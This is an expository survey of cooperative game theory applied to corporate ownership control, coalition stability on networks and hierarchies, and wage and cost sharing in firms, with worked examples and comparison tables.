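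Stach and colleagues argue that minimal winning coalitions are relevant to hostile takeovers because a buyer looks for a group just large enough to win. But the Public Good index, which counts these coalitions, can give strange results. HealthChem owns all of Medallion and can control it alone, yet the index gives HealthChem only 1/12 of the power over Medallion. Baker gets twice as much because Baker belongs to two minimal winning coalitions and HealthChem belongs to one.

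The scaled Banzhaf version has a different drawback, which is that it violates the transfer axiom. Karos and Peters show this with three players. Player 1 gets ½ if players 1 and 2 together control everyone, and also if players 1 and 3 together do. If either pair is enough, the transfer axiom requires player 1 to get 1. The original index gives 1, but the scaled Banzhaf version gives ⅘.

The implicit power index of Jacek Mercik and Krzysztof Lobos (2016) also starts from the Johnston index, but divides each company's power equally among its shareholders. At Volkswagen, this gives Qatar half of Porsche SE's power, although its 10% stake can never change what Porsche SE does. In *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026) object that the index can give power to players who are never critical, and that it often reflects how much others control a player rather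 than how much control the player has. A 2018 revision solves the first problem by dividing each company's power among its shareholders in proportion to their Johnston values.

Abeltino and colleagues also criticize the Karos–Peters index for often reproducing the initial distribution of resources. At Volkswagen, however, Porsche SE has more than half of the votes, but the index gives it only a twelfth of the power.

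The assumption about how small shareholders vote can matter as much as the choice of index. Stach and colleagues also consider the case in which half of the small shareholders' votes go each way. HealthMed can then control HealthChem alone, and the Karos–Peters indices of Speiser and Baker are both 0.63. Speiser's higher index in the table therefore depends on the small shareholders voting as a bloc.

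### Simulating control in large networks

Checking every coalition is impossible in a network of thousands of shareholders. Takayuki Mizuno and colleagues therefore introduced the Network Power Index in 2020, which estimates by simulation how often each owner controls each company. Pannone, Abeltino and colleagues (2026), in *Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI*, describe the procedure:

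1. Label every player as its own controller.
2. For each company, combine the votes of all shareholders that have the same controller.
3. Put these controllers in random order and add up their votes until they reach the quota. Whoever reaches it becomes the company's controller.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times with the new labels, and count how often each player controls each company.

In the example with companies A and B, D controls A and A controls B after the first round. In the second round, A's votes in B count as D's, so D also controls B. The method uses the same random orders as the Shapley–Shubik index, but the players being ordered are groups of shareholders that change from round to round.

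The simulation can get stuck when shareholdings form a loop. Once Speiser is the controller of Medallion, HealthMed and HealthChem, he has a majority in each of them in every later round. One solution is to occasionally give companies their original labels back. In *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks*, Polovnikov, Pospelov and Skougarevskiy (2021) do this with a probability of 1% in their version of the index.

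The Network Power Index gives all the credit to the owner at the end of the chain. The Network Power Flow, which Mizuno and colleagues added in 2023, also gives credit to the companies in between. If $Y$ is the matrix of who controls whom in one round and $d<1$ is a discount for each link, the total influence along all chains is

$$(I-dY)^{-1}=I+dY+d^2Y^2+\cdots$$

One multiplies each entry by the value of the controlled company and averages over many rounds. For example, if X always controls Y, Y always controls Z, and $d$ is 0.9, then Y is credited with 90% of Z's value and X with 81%. These numbers show who transmits control, but they are not shares of a total.

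Pannone and colleagues adapt both measures to determine who controls a particular company. They apply them to the Italian bank UniCredit and the energy company Enel because both operate in strategically important sectors. The study concerns foreign direct investment, which now consists largely of buying stakes in existing companies, often through funds and holding companies. Ownership databases often miss small or foreign shareholders, so the recorded stakes add up to less than 100%. The study therefore compares four assumptions about the missing shares: all known shareholders hold them equally; their owners act independently and can be left out; private shareholders hold them in proportion to their known stakes; or private shareholders hold them equally.

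At UniCredit, a private investment fund with about 3.4% of the shares has about 63.7% of the control under the first two assumptions. But the fund does not disclose its own owners, so the simulation cannot trace control any further. The flow measure attributes most of this influence to another asset manager, a publicly listed company in which the fund is a major shareholder. Pannone and colleagues conclude that the fund appears to be the ultimate owner partly because information is missing.

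The Italian state owns about 23.6% of Enel and is its controlling owner under the first two assumptions. If private shareholders hold all the missing shares equally, control moves to them. More than half of Enel's shares are in the free float, so the result depends heavily on an assumption about shareholders whom the data do not identify.

The 63.7% figure measures how often the fund comes out as controller in a simulation, and is not evidence that the fund has decided anything at UniCredit. Pannone and colleagues write that even a formal state majority does not fully protect Enel from private influence, but the state's 23.6% stake is not a majority. The study shows how sensitive such results are to missing data, but it covers only two companies, so it cannot show how common these patterns are.

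### Following ownership without voting games

Another group of methods passes control along the links without asking which coalitions can win. Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, give a majority shareholder full control of a company and the other shareholders none. If $C_{ij}$ is 1 when $i$ controls $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $v_j$ is the operating revenue of $j$, the network control of $i$ is

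$$c_i=\sum_j C_{ij}v_j+\sum_j C_{ij}c_j.$$

The first sum is the revenue of the companies $i$ controls directly, and the second adds everything those companies control. The formula overcounts when the chain of control forms a loop. If two companies with a revenue of 1 each control each other, the formula gives $c_1=1+c_2$ and $c_2=1+c_1$, which cannot both hold. Vitali and colleagues developed a correction.

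"The Network of Global Corporate Control" traced the owners and subsidiaries of 43,060 transnational corporations in a 2007 database, which gave a network of about 600,000 companies and shareholders. Only 737 of these held 80% of the control over the corporations' revenue. A core of 147 corporations, three quarters of them financial firms, held nearly 40% of that control and had almost full control over itself.

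The result also held under two other methods of inferring control from ownership, in which minority shareholders keep some control. But the methods can differ widely for a single shareholder. A 49% owner facing fifty-one shareholders with 1% each has no control under the majority rule, 49% if control is proportional to shares, and 94% in the voting game. Vitali and colleagues write that no study has shown or ruled out that the 147 corporations have acted as a bloc.

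Polovnikov and colleagues keep control proportional to ownership but give less weight to longer chains. If $A$ is the matrix of direct stakes, their measure, alpha-indirect control, is

$$T=A+\alpha A^2+\alpha^2A^3+\cdots,\qquad 0\le\alpha<1.$$

Only direct stakes count when $\alpha=0$, while chains of every length count almost equally when $\alpha$ is close to 1. A company's ultimate controller is the owner with the largest total among those whom nobody else owns.

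In the example with companies A and B, this calculation ranks the wrong owner first. D controls both companies, but C's total for company B is $0.20+0.32\alpha$ and D's is $0.48\alpha$, so C ranks higher for every possible $\alpha$. Removing stakes below a majority before the calculation, an option Polovnikov and colleagues mention, avoids this error.

The measure nevertheless did better than the Network Power Index on real companies. Polovnikov and colleagues tested it on a British register of 4.2 million companies and checked the results against lists of subsidiaries that parent companies had filed with the US financial regulator. With $\alpha=0.999$, their measure identified the correct parent for 96.1% of 1,007 subsidiaries, compared with about 89% for the Network Power Index and 38.5% for a voting index that uses only direct stakes.

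This test favours methods that can follow long chains, because 61% of the subsidiaries were at least two links away from their parent. It provides much less evidence about contested companies, because firms list subsidiaries they already control. The register also records only stakes above 25%, in three broad bands, so it leaves out most of the small shareholders who make coalitions important. In another 355 cases, the register contained no chain from the parent to the subsidiary. Counting these as failures would lower the success rate from 96% to about 71%.

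Polovnikov and colleagues object that a voting game with a 50% quota can give a large shareholder no control. In one of their examples, one person owns between 50% and 75% of a holding company and another owns between 25% and 50%, so the game gives the second person no control. That is correct for decisions by simple majority, but the second person can block any decision that requires more than 75% of the votes. A separate voting game for each type of decision would describe the second person's power better than a proportional share of control.

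Loops were rare in the British register, where only 517 companies belonged to the core that contains them. The global network of Vitali and colleagues had a core of more than 1,300 companies, each linked to 20 others on average. The choice of method for handling loops therefore matters more for large international groups than for most British companies.

### Which method finds whom?

Abeltino and colleagues rate the main methods on how well they identify ultimate controllers and how well they measure the power of intermediaries:

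| Method | Ultimate controllers | Intermediaries |
|---|---|---|
| Number and closeness of links | Poor | Poor |
| Position on paths between others | Fair | Good |
| Voting indices for a single company | Fair | Poor |
| Karos–Peters and implicit power indices | Good | Fair |
| Concentration of shares | Good | Poor |
| Network control (Vitali and colleagues) | Good | Fair |
| Alpha-indirect control | Excellent | Fair |
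| Network Power Index | Excellent | Fair |
| Network Power Flow | Good | Excellent |
| Cheapest way to buy control | Good | Good |

These ratings are the reviewers' own judgements, not results of a common test, and some are hard to reconcile with the review's text. Concentration measures get a "good" for identifying ultimate controllers, although they describe how unequal the whole distribution is and do not identify anyone. The Network Power Index gets a "fair" for intermediaries, although it gives intermediaries no credit of their own.

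The table is more useful for showing which question each method answers. Tracing ownership is usually enough to find a subsidiary's parent in a chain of majority stakes. If no shareholder has a majority, working out which shareholders can form one together requires a voting game.

### What shareholding data miss

None of these methods can detect an agreement to vote together if the data contain only shareholdings. If Qatar had promised always to vote with the Porsche families, the recorded shareholdings would be the same. But the two would then be a single player, which could control Volkswagen together with Lower Saxony. The combined Karos–Peters index of Qatar and the families would rise only from 1.65 to 1.67, while Lower Saxony's would rise from 0.53 to 0.67, because it would share control with one partner instead of two.

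Stach and colleagues point out that small shareholders can also form a bloc without trading shares, since they sometimes authorize one representative to vote for all of them at a shareholder meeting. Legal rights can separate votes from shares too. In Poland, for example, a "golden share" lets its owner block some majority decisions. In their calculation for Volkswagen, Karos and Peters had to take Lower Saxony's veto from German law, because the percentages alone would have given Porsche SE full control.

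## Can a group gain by breaking away?

In a majority vote among three players, some pair can always gain by breaking away, so the core is empty. Now put the players on the line 1-2-3. Players 1 and 3 can no longer form a majority without player 2, so only two pairs can still win. A stable division must satisfy

$$x_1+x_2\ge1,\qquad x_2+x_3\ge1,\qquad x_1+x_2+x_3=1.$$

The first condition leaves nothing for player 3 and the second leaves nothing for player 1, so the core contains only the division 0, 1, 0. Making player 2 the superior of the other two gives the same restricted game and so the same core.

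Without a graph, players 1 and 3 would respond to this division by forming their own majority. The graph prevents this, which makes the division stable but leaves both players worse off.

### Which graphs guarantee stability?

If a game is superadditive and its communication graph has no cycles, the core of the restricted game is never empty. Van den Brink credits this result to Le Breton, Owen and Weber (1992) and to Gabrielle Demange (1994). Albizuri and Sudhölter (2014) note in *On the Core of Games with Communication Structures* that one only needs to check connected coalitions to tell whether a division of the payoff is in the core. A coalition in several pieces earns the sum of what the pieces earn, so it can't gain by breaking away if none of its pieces can.

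If a network contains a cycle, some superadditive game on it is unstable. One example divides the players on the cycle into three consecutive stretches and lets a coalition earn 1 if it contains at least two whole stretches, and 0 otherwise. Any two coalitions that earn 1 overlap, so the game is superadditive. But each pair of stretches is connected, so a stable division must give each pair at least 1, which is impossible for the same reason as in the majority vote.

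A group can gain by breaking away even if the grand coalition earns more than any other. Demange (2024), in *Stable outcomes in simple cooperative games*, gives an example, simplified here to three players. All three earn 1 together, and any pair earns $b<1$. If everyone can talk to everyone, no division is stable once $b$ exceeds ⅔. If the players are on a line and only neighbors can talk directly, a stable division exists for every $b<1$.

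However, some games with a cycle are still stable. Demange points out that a stable outcome always exists in a market where the only useful coalitions are pairs of one buyer and one seller. If any two people can form a pair, as when students look for roommates, a stable outcome may not exist.

In a hierarchy with a single top player, the core is nonempty whenever the game is monotone. Giving everything to the top player is stable, because coalitions without her earn nothing and coalitions with her cannot earn more than the total she already has. This argument holds under both the conjunctive and the disjunctive rule, even if some players have several superiors. It fails if there are several top players. For example, if nobody has a superior, the majority vote is unstable again.

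Demange had earlier used such results to explain why hierarchies are so common. *On group stability in hierarchies and networks* (Demange, 2004) argues that a hierarchy makes efficient coordination possible by letting only some subgroups block a decision. This explains why a hierarchy can hold together, but not why subordinates would want to join one. In the majority vote, for example, players 1 and 3 get nothing once player 2 is in charge.

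The guarantee also assumes that a group's earnings do not depend on what outsiders do. *Group Stability of Hierarchies in Games With Spillovers* (Currarini, 2007) studies cases where they do. If a group considering leaving expects outsiders to do whatever hurts it most, a stable outcome always exists in a hierarchy. If it expects them to carry on as before, a stable outcome may not exist when groups benefit from each other's activities. A group might then leave because it can enjoy what outsiders produce without contributing.

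### When the Myerson and permission values are unstable

On the line, the Myerson value of the majority vote gives players 1, 2 and 3 shares of ⅙, ⅔ and ⅙. Players 1 and 2 get ⅚ together, and so do players 2 and 3, but either pair could win the whole 1 by breaking away. The same is true of the conjunctive permission value with player 2 in charge.

A group can also gain by breaking away under the disjunctive value. In the diamond, player 1 commands players 2 and 3, and either of these can authorize player 4 to earn 1. Players 2 and 3 get 1/12 each. Players 1, 2 and 4 together get 11/12 but could earn 1 without player 3. Players 1, 3 and 4 could also earn 1 without player 2. The core gives players 2 and 3 nothing and allows any split between players 1 and 4.

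In the five-player network with two routes, the Myerson value gives 1/20 to each of the two replaceable players. The other three could keep one of these shares for themselves by using only one route.

The Myerson value can also be much further from the core. *The average tree solution for cycle-free graph games* (Herings, van der Laan and Talman, 2008) gives an example with players on a line. Players 1 and 2 can earn 8 together, and all the players except player 1 can earn 10 together. The grand coalition also earns 10, so in the core player 1 gets nothing and player 2 gets at least 8. With ten players, the Myerson value gives player 1 3.2 and player 2 only about 4.3. Players 2 to 10 get a total of 6.8 but could earn 10 without player 1.

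The Myerson value is in the core if the restricted game is convex. Anne van den Nouweland and Peter Borm showed in 1991 that the restricted game is convex for every convex original game if the graph is cycle-complete, meaning that all players on any cycle have direct links to each other. Trees and complete graphs are cycle-complete. A square is not, and if players at its opposite corners need each other to earn 1, the other two players offer competing routes between them, and the payoffs are the same as in the disjunctive diamond.

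Convexity of the restricted game is sufficient for the Myerson value to be stable, but not necessary. In the game where each pair earns $b$, the Myerson value on the line gives each end player $\tfrac13-\tfrac b6$. An end player can get at most $1-b$ in the core, so the value is stable up to $b=\tfrac45$, although the restricted game is convex only up to $b=\tfrac12$. For $b$ between $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac45$, no division is stable when all three players are linked, but the Myerson value becomes stable when the link between players 1 and 3 is removed.

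The same thing happens in the sale. The Shapley value is unstable if all three players can talk. If player 2 has to carry offers between the other two, he gets more, but nobody can gain by excluding him.

In a hierarchy, the conjunctive rule turns every monotone convex game into another convex game, because a player who can act in each of two coalitions can also act in their intersection. The conjunctive permission value of such a game is therefore in the core. Under the disjunctive rule, a player who can act in two coalitions may be unable to act in their intersection. In the diamond, for example, player 4 can act in {1, 2, 4} and in {1, 3, 4} but not in {1, 4}. The diamond's original game is convex, since only player 4 produces anything, but the disjunctive restricted game is not.

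### Treating each player as the root

Demange's proof that trees are stable also shows how to find a stable division. Choose any player $i$ as the root and direct all links away from $i$. Each player $j$ then heads a branch $B^i_j$, which consists of $j$ and all of $j$'s subordinates. Pay each player what they add by joining the branches directly below them:

$$t^i_j=v(B^i_j)-\sum_h v(B^i_h),$$

where $h$ runs over $j$'s direct subordinates. These payoffs are the hierarchical outcome for root $i$.

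In a superadditive game, this outcome is always in the core. The payoffs within a branch add up to the branch's worth, because the other terms cancel. If a connected coalition $S$ has highest member $j$, the branch headed by $j$ consists of $S$ and possibly some smaller branches that hang from it. The members of $S$ therefore get the worth of $j$'s branch minus the worths of those smaller branches. By superadditivity, this is at least $v(S)$.

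The average tree solution of Herings and colleagues averages these hierarchical outcomes over all possible roots. If the graph has several components, the solution averages within each one. Since the hierarchical outcomes all satisfy the core's conditions, their average does too.

In the majority vote on the line, the average is simple because every root gives 0, 1, 0. With player 1 as the root, for example, player 3 earns 0 alone, player 2 adds 1 by joining player 3, and player 1 adds nothing. The sale gives more varied results. Suppose both buyers can talk to the seller but not to each other:

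| Root | Seller (1) | Buyer at 20 (2) | Buyer at 30 (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 3 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 26⅔ | 0 | 3⅓ |

Each row shows a sale to player 3 at one of the two extreme prices in the core. The average tree solution sets the price at 26⅔, and player 2 gets nothing. The Myerson value gives him 1⅔, the same as if no link were missing, because the two buyers could not earn anything together even if they were linked.

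The average tree solution is also easy to compute. Removing any one link from a connected tree leaves two parts, and the solution depends only on the worths of all such parts and of the grand coalition. A tree with 30 players has 29 links, so the solution uses 59 worths whatever the tree's shape, while the Myerson value can depend on the worth of every connected coalition.

### Sharing a link's gain by headcount

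Herings and colleagues replace Myerson's fairness axiom with component fairness. Deleting a link $ij$ in a graph without cycles splits a component into a part $K^i$ that contains $i$ and a part $K^j$ that contains $j$. Myerson compares what $i$ and $j$ lose. Component fairness compares the average loss in the two parts:

$$\frac1{|K^i|}\sum_{h\in K^i}\bigl[f_h(v,L)-f_h(v,L\setminus\{ij\})\bigr]=\frac1{|K^j|}\sum_{h\in K^j}\bigl[f_h(v,L)-f_h(v,L\setminus\{ij\})\bigr].$$

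Component efficiency and component fairness together determine the average tree solution on graphs without cycles. Under this solution, each of the two parts joined by a link gets what it could earn without the link, plus a share of the link's gain proportional to its number of players.

In the sale, the link between the seller and player 3 raises the total from 20 to 30. Player 3 is one of three players, so he gets a third of the extra 10. The link between the seller and player 2 adds nothing, so player 2 gets nothing, and the seller gets the remaining 26⅔. This proof needs no induction, unlike the one for the Myerson value, because component efficiency fixes the total for each part after the link is deleted.

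Component fairness also explains why players 1 and 2 get ⅓ and ⅔, rather than the Myerson value's ½ each, when they earn 1 together on the line 1-2-3. Player 2's side of the link between them contains two of the three players, so it gets ⅔, and player 2 receives all of this because player 3 contributes nothing. More generally, a connected coalition's dividend is split in proportion to its members' weights, where each member has a weight of 1, plus 1 for every outsider connected to the coalition through that member.

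Herings and colleagues argue that the gain belongs to both groups because all their members take part in the cooperation. This is reasonable if two villages build a bridge that everyone uses, but less convincing if most members are idle. If player 2's group had eight idle players instead of one, player 1 would get only a tenth of the payoff, even though players 1 and 2 would still be equally necessary. We cannot use stability to choose between the two axioms here, because every split between players 1 and 2 is in the core.

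### Average trees in a chain of command

For a hierarchy in which everyone below the top has one direct superior, the average tree permission value applies the average tree solution to the restricted game, ignoring the direction of the arrows. When player 2 is in charge of the majority vote, this again gives 0, 1, 0.

Van den Brink and colleagues characterize the rule by efficiency, the inessential player property and permission component fairness. The last axiom requires that if a superior forbids a subordinate $j$ and everyone below $j$ to work, the average loss in $j$'s branch equals the average loss among all the other players. If the axiom instead requires only the superior and $j$ to lose equally, the result is the conjunctive permission value.

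The forbidden branch earns nothing, so the axiom fixes its total payoff. If $B_j$ is the branch headed by $j$, its members together get

$$\frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\bigl[v(N)-v(N\setminus B_j)\bigr].$$

A department with a quarter of the staff therefore gets a quarter of what the organization would lose without it.

Suppose each player in a chain from 1 to 2 to 3 produces 1. Player 3's branch contains a third of the players and adds 1, so player 3 gets ⅓. The branch of players 2 and 3 contains two thirds of the players and adds 2, so it gets 4/3 in total. Player 2 therefore gets 1, and player 1 gets the remaining 5/3. Under the conjunctive permission value, player 3 also gets ⅓, but player 2 gets ⅙ less and player 1 gets ⅙ more.

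The average tree permission value is in the core in every monotone game. Two coalitions with no common member cannot both contain the top player, so at least one of them earns nothing. The restricted game is therefore superadditive even if the original game is not.

### Minimizing the largest complaint

The average tree solution as defined here needs a graph without cycles, so it does not apply to the diamond. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, applies to any restricted game $r$. It starts from each coalition's complaint, the amount by which its worth exceeds its payoff:

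$$e(S,x)=r(S)-\sum_{i\in S}x_i.$$

The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest complaint as small as possible, among those that give every player at least what they can earn alone. If several divisions tie, it minimizes the second-largest complaint, and so on. A division is in the core exactly when no complaint is positive, so the nucleolus is in the core whenever the core is not empty.

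In the disjunctive diamond, any payment to player 2 or 3 would give the coalition of the other three players a positive complaint, so both get 0. If player 1 gets $t$ and player 4 gets $1-t$, the complaints that depend on $t$ are all $-t$ or $-(1-t)$. The larger of the two is smallest when $t=\tfrac12$, so the nucleolus is ½, 0, 0, ½.

When the two buyers in the sale are linked only to the seller, the nucleolus gives a price of 25 dollars. At a price of $p$, the seller and player 2 have a complaint of $20-p$, because they could gain 20 by trading with each other and together get $p$ from the deal. Player 3 has a complaint of $p-30$, because he gains $30-p$ from the deal and would get nothing without it. At 25 both complaints are −5, so each side is 5 dollars better off than if it refused the deal.

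Computing the nucleolus usually means solving a series of optimization problems with a condition for every coalition, which soon becomes impractical as the number of players grows. If the core of a game on a graph is not empty, the nucleolus depends only on connected coalitions, because a disconnected coalition's complaint is the sum of its parts' complaints. On a long line, connected coalitions are a tiny fraction of all coalitions.

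The nucleolus is even quicker to compute if players produce independently in a hierarchy where nobody has more than one direct superior. The core then requires only that no player gets a negative payoff and that no branch below the top gets more than it produces. With $n$ players there are $2n-1$ such conditions, and they are enough to find the nucleolus. In the chain where each player produces 1, the nucleolus payoffs are 7/4, 3/4 and 1/2 from top to bottom, so the player at the bottom keeps half of her output instead of a third.

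### Should stability come first?

The following table compares the rules in four examples. The sale is the version in which the buyers are linked only to the seller, and the last row describes every stable division:

| Rule | Majority vote on the line | 1 and 2 earn 1 on the line 1-2-3 | Sale | Disjunctive diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of the restricted game | ⅙, ⅔, ⅙ | ½, ½, 0 | 21⅔, 1⅔, 6⅔ | 5/12, 1/12, 1/12, 5/12 |
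| Position value | ¼, ½, ¼ | ½, ½, 0 | 20, 2½, 7½ | not defined |
| Average tree solution | 0, 1, 0 | ⅓, ⅔, 0 | 26⅔, 0, 3⅓ | not defined |
| Nucleolus | 0, 1, 0 | ½, ½, 0 | 25, 0, 5 | ½, 0, 0, ½ |
| Core | 0, 1, 0 only | any split between 1 and 2 | price from 20 to 30, nothing for 2 | any split between 1 and 4 |

The main argument for stability is that an unstable division gives some coalition a reason to leave. Albizuri and Sudhölter offer another, based on consistency. Suppose player 2 accepts ⅔ in the majority vote on the line, and players 1 and 3 negotiate over the remaining ⅓. Each can argue that he could win with player 2, give him his ⅔, and keep ⅓. They cannot both get ⅓, so the negotiation fails. If player 2 gets 1, players 1 and 3 have nothing to negotiate over, and nobody has a better offer.

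This version of the test adds a link between two remaining players if they could previously communicate through players who have left. Among games with a nonempty core, the core is the only solution that passes the test and satisfies three other axioms, provided the supply of potential players is unlimited. The first two axioms require a solution to always contain at least one division and never give a player less than they could earn alone. The third requires that if a solution contains one division for each of two games, it also contains the sum of those divisions for the sum of the games.

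Stability is a weak standard in hierarchies because, in a monotone game, the core always contains the division that gives everything to the top player. If one checks only coalitions that can act without anyone else's permission, subordinates' payoffs have no lower limit. A subordinate alone is not such a coalition, so a division could count as stable however much it charges her for working.

In other cases the core seems too strict. It gives players 2 and 3 in the diamond nothing, which is implausible if they can agree to give permission only jointly. Demange also mentions the criticism that blocking is short-sighted, because a coalition that leaves does not consider who might break it up next. For example, players 1 and 2 could reject the Myerson division of the majority vote and take ¼ and ¾, but player 3 could then offer player 2 more. Player 1 might foresee this and keep the original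 ⅙.

Under the Shapley value, if a coalition becomes more productive and nothing else changes, none of its members gets less. Young proved in 1985 that with five or more players, no rule that always selects a division from a nonempty core can guarantee this. On trees, however, both properties are possible. The average tree solution subtracts only the worths of branches a player does not belong to when calculating that player's payoff, so a member never loses when a coalition's worth rises.

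On a tree, then, a division can be stable without punishing players for belonging to a more productive coalition, but this requires sharing gains by headcount. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether coalitions can leave. Business partners can often take their customers with them, so a division outside the core may not last. The players in the diamond may be unable to leave if the organization owns the equipment, and then an unstable division can survive for years.

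## What does the rule imply for wages, liability and shared costs?

Employees who cannot work without the firm's equipment have little to gain by breaking away. The wages they can expect then depend on who can stop whom from producing. *Vertical Wage Differences in Hierarchically Structured Firms* (van den Brink, 2008) uses the conjunctive permission value to derive wages in such a firm. The firm is a directed tree in which only the workers, who have no subordinates, produce anything. Each worker needs permission to produce from every manager above them.

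### One manager, two workers

Suppose a manager supervises two workers. If each worker produces 1 independently of the other, each splits this output equally with the manager, so the manager earns 1 and each worker earns ½. If it takes both workers to produce 1, all three people are necessary and each earns ⅓.

These examples are the two extremes of a general result. If production is monotone, a manager earns at least as much as any direct subordinate. If production is also convex, meaning that a worker never adds less when more colleagues are present, the manager earns at most the sum of the direct subordinates' wages.

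Both limits on the manager's wage follow from what a coalition loses when different people leave it. If the manager leaves, the coalition loses the work of everyone below her. This is at least as much as it loses if one direct subordinate leaves, since that disables only one branch. For the upper limit, the branches below the manager can be treated as leaving one after another. By convexity, the coalition loses the most from a branch leaving when all the others are still there, so the total loss is at most the sum of the losses from each branch leaving alone. The Shapley value gives coalitions of the same size the same weight for every player, so both inequalities also hold for the wages.

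The upper limit may not hold without convexity. In the earlier example, where either of two workers can do a single job, the manager supervises only these two but earns four times as much as each of them.

A manager's span of control is the number of their direct subordinates. If every manager has the same span $s$ and the workers are interchangeable, a manager in a firm with convex production earns between 1 and $s$ times as much as each direct subordinate. Economists such as Oliver Williamson had often assumed these limits, but here they follow from the sharing rule.

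Where the ratio falls within the limits depends on how much the workers need each other. A standard way to vary this is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. If $k$ of $m$ equally skilled workers are present, they produce

$$\left(\frac km\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad 0<\rho\le 1,$$

where full output is 1. If $\rho=1$, the workers' contributions simply add up. The closer $\rho$ is to 0, the less a partial workforce can produce. With two workers, the wages are as follows:

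| $\rho$ | Output of one worker alone | Manager's wage | Each worker's wage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 5/12 | 7/24 | 1.43 |
| 1/3 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 5/16 | 1.20 |
| Close to 0 | Almost 0 | About 1/3 | About 1/3 | About 1 |

If neither worker can produce anything without the other, each can stop all production, just as the manager can, so all three earn the same. If each worker can produce without the other, a worker who refuses to work stops only half of the output, while the manager can still stop all of it.

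### Taller firms

Suppose one director supervises two managers, who each supervise two workers. If each worker independently produces 1, the worker, their manager and the director share that output equally. Each worker then earns ⅓, each manager ⅔ and the director 4/3, so pay doubles with each step up. If production instead needs all four workers, all seven people earn the same.

In the first case, each of the three levels gets a third of the output. With five levels, the workers together would get only a fifth, however many there were. This seems an implausible description of real wages, because an extra layer of managers who add nothing would reduce every worker's pay.

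The lower limit on a manager's pay also applies to some organizations that are not trees. Gilles and colleagues return to their organization of six players, in which player 4 has two direct superiors. Players 5 and 6 are now the only workers. Each can produce 1 alone, and together they produce 5. The payoffs are:

| Player | Role | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager above everyone | 13/12 |
| 2 | Manager above players 4 and 6 | 9/12 |
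| 3 | Manager above player 5 | 10/12 |
| 4 | Manager above player 6 | 9/12 |
| 5 | Worker | 10/12 |
| 6 | Worker | 9/12 |

The four managers receive about 68% of the output. Without the hierarchy, the workers would get 2½ each. Players 2, 3 and 4 each oversee only one worker and earn the same as that worker. Player 1 earns more because both workers need her permission.

### Comparison with pay data

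Ortín-Ángel and Salas-Fumás (2002), in *Compensation and Span of Control in Hierarchical Organizations*, studied the pay of 9,694 managers in 669 Spanish firms between 1990 and 1992. They did not set out to test van den Brink's model, but they estimated both quantities that it relates: how much more managers earn than their direct subordinates, and how many direct subordinates they have. Their estimates for general managers, converted from logarithms, are:

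| Area of the firm | Pay relative to the next level down | Span of control |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 1.58 | 4.0 |
| Marketing | 1.33 | 3.5 |
| Finance | 1.60 | 4.5 |
| Personnel | 1.51 | 4.8 |

The study covers five steps of the hierarchy in each of the four areas. Pay ratios were above 1 in all 20 cases and below the span of control in 19. The exception was the lowest step in marketing, where the estimated ratio was 1.22 and the span was 1.02. This difference was not statistically significant.

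The data fit the limits but are weak evidence for the rule, because the limits are wide and many other theories also predict that managers earn more than one subordinate but less than all of them together. Ortín-Ángel and Salas-Fumás derive the same prediction from a model in which firms put more talented people in higher positions. In their data, differences in education, age and time in the job account for about half of the variation in pay that hierarchical level explains. The permission model does not include these differences. A better test would check whether pay ratios are higher in firms where workers depend less on each other.

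### Measuring leadership

An organization chart can be used to assess leadership as well as pay. Flores, Molina and Tejada (2025), in *Measuring leadership and productivity in an organisational structure*, propose a score for how much value each person could add by leading a team. They start from a chart without directed cycles, in which a person may have several potential superiors but can follow only one on a given project. Each possible set of choices divides the organization into teams, each a tree with one leader at the top.

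In every such division, a person's contribution is the worth of the group they lead minus the worths of the groups their direct subordinates lead. This is their hierarchical outcome, as in the average tree solution. The average forest measure is the average of these contributions over all divisions, each equally likely.

Their example has five people. Player 1 can lead players 2 and 3, player 5 can also lead player 2, and player 2 leads player 4. A team of $k$ people is worth $k-1$. The only open question is whether player 2 follows player 1 or player 5:

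| Player 2 follows | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Player 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 1½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 3 |

The average total, here 3, is the organization's productivity. A single team of all five people would be worth 4, but the chart does not allow this because nobody can lead both player 1 and player 5. An organization always reaches its full worth if a chain of command leads from one person at the top to everyone else. People further down can still have several potential superiors, so the organization does not have to be a tree.

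Flores and colleagues illustrate the measure with small invented charts, so it is unclear how well it would identify good leaders in practice. The measure also depends on the assumption that people are equally likely to follow any of their potential superiors. The scores would work poorly as wages, since player 4 scores 0 even though any team loses 1 when she leaves.

### Each contribution shared along a path

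The wage calculation is simplest when people produce independently of each other, and the same calculation applies to several problems that have nothing to do with firms. Brânzei, Fragnelli and Tijs (2002), in *Tree-connected peer group situations and peer group games*, study trees in which every player $i$, including managers, can contribute an amount $a_i\ge0$, but only if everyone above them cooperates. Player $i$'s peer group $P(i)$ consists of $i$ and all of $i$'s superiors. A coalition earns the contributions of those members whose whole peer group belongs to it:

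$$v(S)=\sum_{i:\,P(i)\subseteq S}a_i.$$

Each contribution $a_j$ is the dividend of the peer group $P(j)$, so the Shapley value splits it equally along the path from $j$ to the top:

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{j:\,i\in P(j)}\frac{a_j}{|P(j)|}.$$

For example, suppose player 1 is above player 2, player 2 is above players 3 and 4, and player 3 is above player 5. The coalition of players 1, 2 and 5 earns only $a_1+a_2$, because player 5 cannot contribute without player 3. Player 2 gets $a_2/2+a_3/3+a_4/3+a_5/4$.

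Peer group games are convex, so these payoffs are always in the core. In the following applications, being above someone need not mean being their boss:

| Situation | Amount that belongs to a player | Who shares it equally |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding ring | Gap between the player's valuation and the next lower one | The player and everyone with a higher valuation |
| Successive wrongs | Damage that the player's act added | The player and all earlier wrongdoers |
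| Polluted river | Cost of cleaning the player's stretch | The player and everyone upstream |
| Runway | Extra cost compared with the next shorter runway | The player's plane and all larger planes |
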